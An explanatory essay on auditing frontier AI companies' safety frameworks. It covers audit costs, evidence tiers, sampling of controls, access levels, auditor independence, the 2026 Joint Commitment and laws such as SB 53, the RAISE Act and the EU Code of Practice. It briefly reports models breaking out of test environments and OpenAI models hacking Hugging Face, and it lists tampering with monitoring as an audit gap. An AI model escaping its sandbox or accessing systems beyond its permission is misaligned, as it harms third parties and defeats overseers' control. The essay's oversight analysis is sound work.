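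Detailed commitments are also expensive. Testing 12 models for 200 hours each takes 2,400 hours, which at an assumed $300 an hour costs $720,000 a year before the auditor's fee. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a start-up might not be able to. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth for start-ups that reach the frontier, and notes that the blueprint leaves open who would pay. Exempting small companies would save them money, but it would be risky because a small company can build a dangerous model. It would be safer to exempt models with weak capabilities, whoever makes them, and to subsidise the tests for small developers whose models are more capable.

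## Choosing auditors, giving them access and making commitments enforceable

A company that makes a checkable commitment can still hire a friendly auditor, withhold the important records or ignore the findings. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine these choices for reviews in which an outsider assesses whether a company is following its own safety framework. They call this a review because "audit" usually implies a more formal process and stronger assurance. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission such reviews.

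### What a review of a safety framework involves

The reviewer first turns the framework into controls that can be tested. Suppose a company promises to keep its safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough to use) accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues break a promise like this into controls such as naming two staff members to monitor the safety case, reviewing likely threats every quarter and meeting after each release. The reviewer can answer yes or no for each control, which is much easier than deciding whether the whole safety case is accurate.

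The reviewer then needs evidence, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, system cards | Who is supposed to be responsible |
| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | Whether the procedures exist |
| Operational | Staff interviews, walkthroughs, attendance at meetings | Whether staff follow them |
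| Technical | Test results, system logs, the reviewer's own tests | Whether the safeguards work on the real system |

For example, a framework might require a committee to approve every release. Board minutes can show that the committee exists, and an email can show that it approved a particular model. But a reviewer might need an interview to learn that the members had ten minutes to read the test results, and system logs to check whether the company released the version they approved. A reviewer who sees only the top row could miss all of this.

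Companies have good reasons to limit access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents linked to outside firms at public companies between 2000 and 2020, and a reviewer's notes on a developer's defences would be valuable to a thief. Other sensitive industries manage the risk by having reviewers read documents in secure rooms and logging every file they open. Employees may be less candid in interviews if they fear retaliation or stand to gain financially from a release. Private interviews help if employees believe that managers won't find out who said what.

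Reviewers usually test a random sample of the controls. If a company has *N* controls, *k* of them have failed and the reviewer tests *n*, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If five of 100 controls have failed, a sample of 20 has a 68% chance of including a failure, and the reviewer would have to test 45 controls to raise that chance to 95%. If only one control has failed, a sample of 45 has a 45% chance of including it. Random sampling is therefore good at detecting general carelessness but can easily miss a single dangerous gap, so a reviewer should test every control whose failure could be catastrophic and sample the rest.

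The company also has to decide what the findings will affect and who will see them. It might go ahead with releases whatever the findings, or hold them back until it has fixed problems in key areas. It can publish a detailed report, a summary, or only the fact that a review took place. In the most minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads high-level documents, and the company announces that a review happened but doesn't delay any release to wait for the result. The company could describe this in a press release in the same words as a review that included staff interviews and system logs.

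Staff may follow the rules more carefully when they know a review is coming. A company can use this effect by scheduling a review before each major release, when care matters most, although a slow review would delay the product.

### Following the rules and having good rules

A compliance review doesn't assess whether the framework itself is any good, so a company could pass by fully following a framework like Cohere's, which scored 8% in the SaferAI study. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework and the way the company carries it out are enough to control the risks.

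The two jobs need different skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms highly for compliance work and handling sensitive information, but low for AI expertise. Testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had no experience of compliance reviews. An accounting firm could lead the review and hire a testing organisation as a subcontractor. One of them should still take responsibility for the overall conclusion, or each could blame the other for a missed problem.

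The choice between limited and reasonable assurance is a separate decision about how firmly the auditor can state a conclusion. An auditor who tested 20 of the 100 controls and found no failures might be able to give limited assurance that the company had followed its framework, but probably not reasonable assurance. Neither level of assurance would show that the framework was adequate.

### Four levels of access

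*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for AI companies, based largely on how much the auditor can see and how much it has to trust the company. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access and length | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Testing a model through a software connection, with a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
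| 2: moderate | Deeper access to models, internal records and staff, for months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Full access to all models, with continuous monitoring over years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, that assume the company may cheat | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

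At level 1, an auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, it might report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The second report is much more useful for checking a safety framework. Level 2 auditors also verify that the model they examined is the one the company released, which might have settled the argument over Gemini 3 Deep Think.

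Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Their label for level 1, "limited assurance", is easy to confuse with the accounting term, and they acknowledge that some standards in other fields wouldn't count level 1 work as an audit. A company that announces an audit should therefore state the level of access as well as the level of assurance.

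Price is a weak reason for a large developer to stop at level 1. California's frontier AI law places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. The shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious obstacle. Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that could win audit contracts, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in expanding the market. But the paper also lists what each level would fail to detect, which someone selling audits would have less reason to emphasise.

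They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when something important changes. If an auditor finishes in March and the company releases a new model in April, the March report gives little assurance about the new model. The report should name the exact model version it covers, its safeguards and the kinds of change that would require a new check.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor's fee needs to be the same whatever it finds, but Brundage and colleagues point out that the auditor may still hope the company will hire it again. Other industries therefore question an auditor's independence if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. These limits are hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few clients. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories of the Joint Commitment and charged them equally would get 16.7% of its fees from each. It would need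 at least seven equal clients to fall below 15%, and 11 to fall below 10%.

A large accounting firm would pass this test easily because it has thousands of other clients. But the partner who runs its AI audits might depend on one or two of those audits for promotion, so it would be worth applying the test to the audit team too.

Brundage and colleagues want urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could use it to appoint and pay the auditors. Lead auditors should also own no shares in the company, and people moving between a developer and its auditor should wait before working on the audit. If a company refuses to hand over evidence without an adequate reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

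Some proposals would place outsiders inside the company. Amodei has called for teams with "employee-like access", and OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make developers embed outside evaluators in their development process, according to Rubio-Licht. An embedded team could find a problem months before release, when it is easier to fix. But people who work beside a company's staff every day may become reluctant to criticise them, so someone other than the company should pay the team and rotate its members.

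*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026) draws on Nossel's experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. Meta has to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts but may reject its broader policy recommendations. An AI auditor's powers could be split in a similar way, for example by letting it block a release that breaks the framework but only recommend changes to the framework itself.

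### What the Joint Commitment leaves open

The September 2026 Joint Commitment calls for an independent outside "auditor or evaluator". Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The commitment also doesn't specify what the public will see. One signatory could meet it by hiring a small testing firm for three weeks and keeping the report secret, and another by giving a team of accountants and AI specialists a year and publishing their conclusions.

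Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may do the work would probably bring it business. Her description of the gap is still correct, as anyone can confirm by reading the two-page document. Her preferred remedies deserve more scrutiny. Accreditation can show that an auditor follows sound procedures, but it doesn't prove that the auditor could find a dangerous ability that a model was hiding. Her argument about conflicts of interest is stronger, because nothing in the accord clearly prevents a firm from helping a developer design its safety controls and then assessing them.

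The White House's December announcement set dates but did not define these terms, and its wording created new problems. In September, the outsider was to assess whether a company's controls work. The companies have now agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could monitor a model's behaviour all year without checking whether the company's staff respond to warnings.

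The September text also covered models that access systems in "unintended" ways, while the December statement refers to "unexpected" ways. A developer whose models have broken out of test environments before might expect another break-out without intending it. Under the December wording, the developer could argue that its controls don't have to prevent such a break-out.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order. According to Stan's list of dates, the companies must hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, a month before their minimum internal standards are due. The auditor may therefore start before it has any standards to measure the company against. It could help make the draft standards easier to test, but if it wrote them, it would later be checking its own work. The companies also only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January, so a company that misses that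 date has not clearly broken a promise.

Since the first deadline covers only hiring, there may be no findings until well into 2027. A signatory that wanted readers to trust those findings could, before the audit begins, publish the auditor's name, fee and other work for the company, along with the audit's scope and the access the auditor will have. It could also promise to publish the auditor's conclusion, whatever it is.

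### What the laws make compulsory

California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers' own safety promises legally binding by requiring them to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. But the framework only has to describe how the developer approaches subjects such as danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, so the developer still decides what most of the promises are. For example, a developer could arguably meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it consults them when it sees fit.

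SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework. A company that skips a test its framework requires has broken the duty to comply, even if it admits this immediately. If it also tells the public that it ran the test, it has probably broken the ban on false statements too. The ban excludes good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which could protect a company that sincerely misread an ambiguous rule. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, so the critics who complained about GPT-5.3-Codex could not sue under this law themselves.

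New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish and follow a framework. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. A deadline in hours is easy to check, but the developer still has to decide whether an event meets the definition of an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

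Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and, unlike the California and New York laws, requires annual independent audits from 2028. However, an audit of whether a company complies with its own framework can only be as demanding as that framework.

The EU Code of Practice has more detailed requirements. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and they must give the European Commission's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model the rules cover. The AI Office can easily check whether it has received a report, but judging whether the risk was acceptable is harder because each company sets its own criteria. However, the Commission doesn't have to rely on the company's documents, because the AI Act lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

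| Instrument | What an outsider or official can check | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Whether it published a framework and followed it | Most thresholds and safeguards in the framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, and whether it reported incidents in 72 hours | Most of the framework, and whether an event first appears to be an incident |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Whether it had an independent audit each year from 2028 | Most of the framework |
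| EU Code of Practice | Whether it submitted its framework and model reports | What level of systemic risk is acceptable |

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU limit would be €300 million.

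### Laws against misleading claims

A company that makes false safety claims can break the law even where no AI law applies. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. A developer that advertised outside tests of every model but skipped some would risk FTC action. It would be much harder for the FTC to act against a developer for saying it takes safety seriously, because that claim is too vague to be false. Enforcement also depends on political priorities. Duball noted that when President Trump listed agencies that could deal with bad actors in AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

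Securities law protects investors from false or misleading statements about matters important to their decisions. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. The law gives companies some protection for forecasts that come with proper warnings, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's safety statements in the prospectus for its offering therefore carry more legal risk than the same statements in a blog post. Duball reports that Anthropic warns in the prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

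These laws don't generally make a company keep its promises. If a developer sincerely promises to pause under certain conditions and changes its policy a year later, it has not necessarily misled anyone. Its legal position would be weaker if it repeated the promise to customers or investors after deciding to drop it.

Someone harmed may also be able to sue without pointing to a broken promise. According to Duball, OpenAI faces a class action under a California law against unauthorised computer access because its models hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

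### Why penalties may make frameworks thinner

Fines for breaking its own rules give a company a reason to write fewer of them. Suppose a company makes *m* commitments, has the same probability *p* of breaking each one during a year, and pays a fine of *F* for each breach:

expected fines = *m* × *p* × *F*

If a company has ten commitments, a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year and a fine of $1 million per breach, its expected fines are 10 × 5% × $1 million = $500,000 a year. If the company removed five commitments, its expected fines would fall to $250,000, even if doing so made its models more dangerous.

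These sums are small for a frontier developer, which may worry more about bad publicity and legal fees. But the risk of bad publicity also discourages clear rules, because journalists can more easily report a breach of a clear rule than the absence of one. Anthropic's thinner framework for California fits this explanation, but one example can't establish a pattern.

Companies also face pressure to keep their commitments detailed. A hospital or insurer may prefer a developer with detailed commitments, and staff may object if managers remove them. SB 53 requires a framework to cover a list of subjects, so a company can't publish an empty one. These pressures are probably too weak to rely on, because a customer would have to read several frameworks closely to notice that one was less detailed.

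The law could fine companies for failing to meet a common minimum, whatever their own frameworks contain. A company would then gain nothing by deleting a promise that the minimum already covers. This is better than removing the penalties, which would solve the problem only by making the promises voluntary again. For promises above the minimum, the law could require companies to disclose breaches promptly and fine them only for concealing one. Some companies might promise more than they intended to deliver, but the public would at least find out when they failed.

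### Who should write the standards

Legislators could set the common minimum themselves. They might require every large developer to have outsiders test each new model before release, keep the records for five years and publish the auditor's conclusion. These requirements should become outdated fairly slowly because they concern procedure. Dean Ball's objection to prescriptive laws applies mainly to laws that specify particular tests and pass marks.

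Technical standards therefore need an organisation that can revise them quickly. The industry body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites. The talks followed a July 2026 essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

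FINRA is hard to copy because most brokers who deal with the public have to join it and the SEC supervises it. A voluntary AI body would have neither advantage, and a company that disliked a ruling could leave. If three developers controlled the body, they could choose standards that they already met or that smaller competitors couldn't afford. Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese developers test one another's models instead. They have the skills, but each would have a commercial reason to exaggerate a rival's faults, and testing could expose trade secrets.

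Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body the US Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of public companies. A non-profit organisation would set standards for AI auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, while the government would have the final say on its standards. This would address most of what Desai found missing from the Joint Commitment. But it wouldn't prevent thin frameworks, because even a good auditor can only check compliance with the rules it is given.

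Under a third approach, a government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to write and enforce detailed rules. Each developer would have to choose a regulator. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a version of this. Competing regulators might develop better tests than a single public agency could, and they could pay salaries that attract AI specialists. But developers could choose the most lenient regulator, and the government would need enough expertise to notice. A private regulator with six clients would face the same problem as an auditor with six, since losing one could cost it a sixth of its income.

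Licensed regulators therefore look the riskiest of the three approaches while there are so few frontier developers. A legal minimum combined with an independent standard-setter is more promising, because the law would stop companies from opting out and the standard-setter could keep the tests current. The law would also have to make companies fix the failures auditors find and, as Miranda Bogen told Rubio-Licht, provide a way to report failed safety checks to relevant people outside the company.
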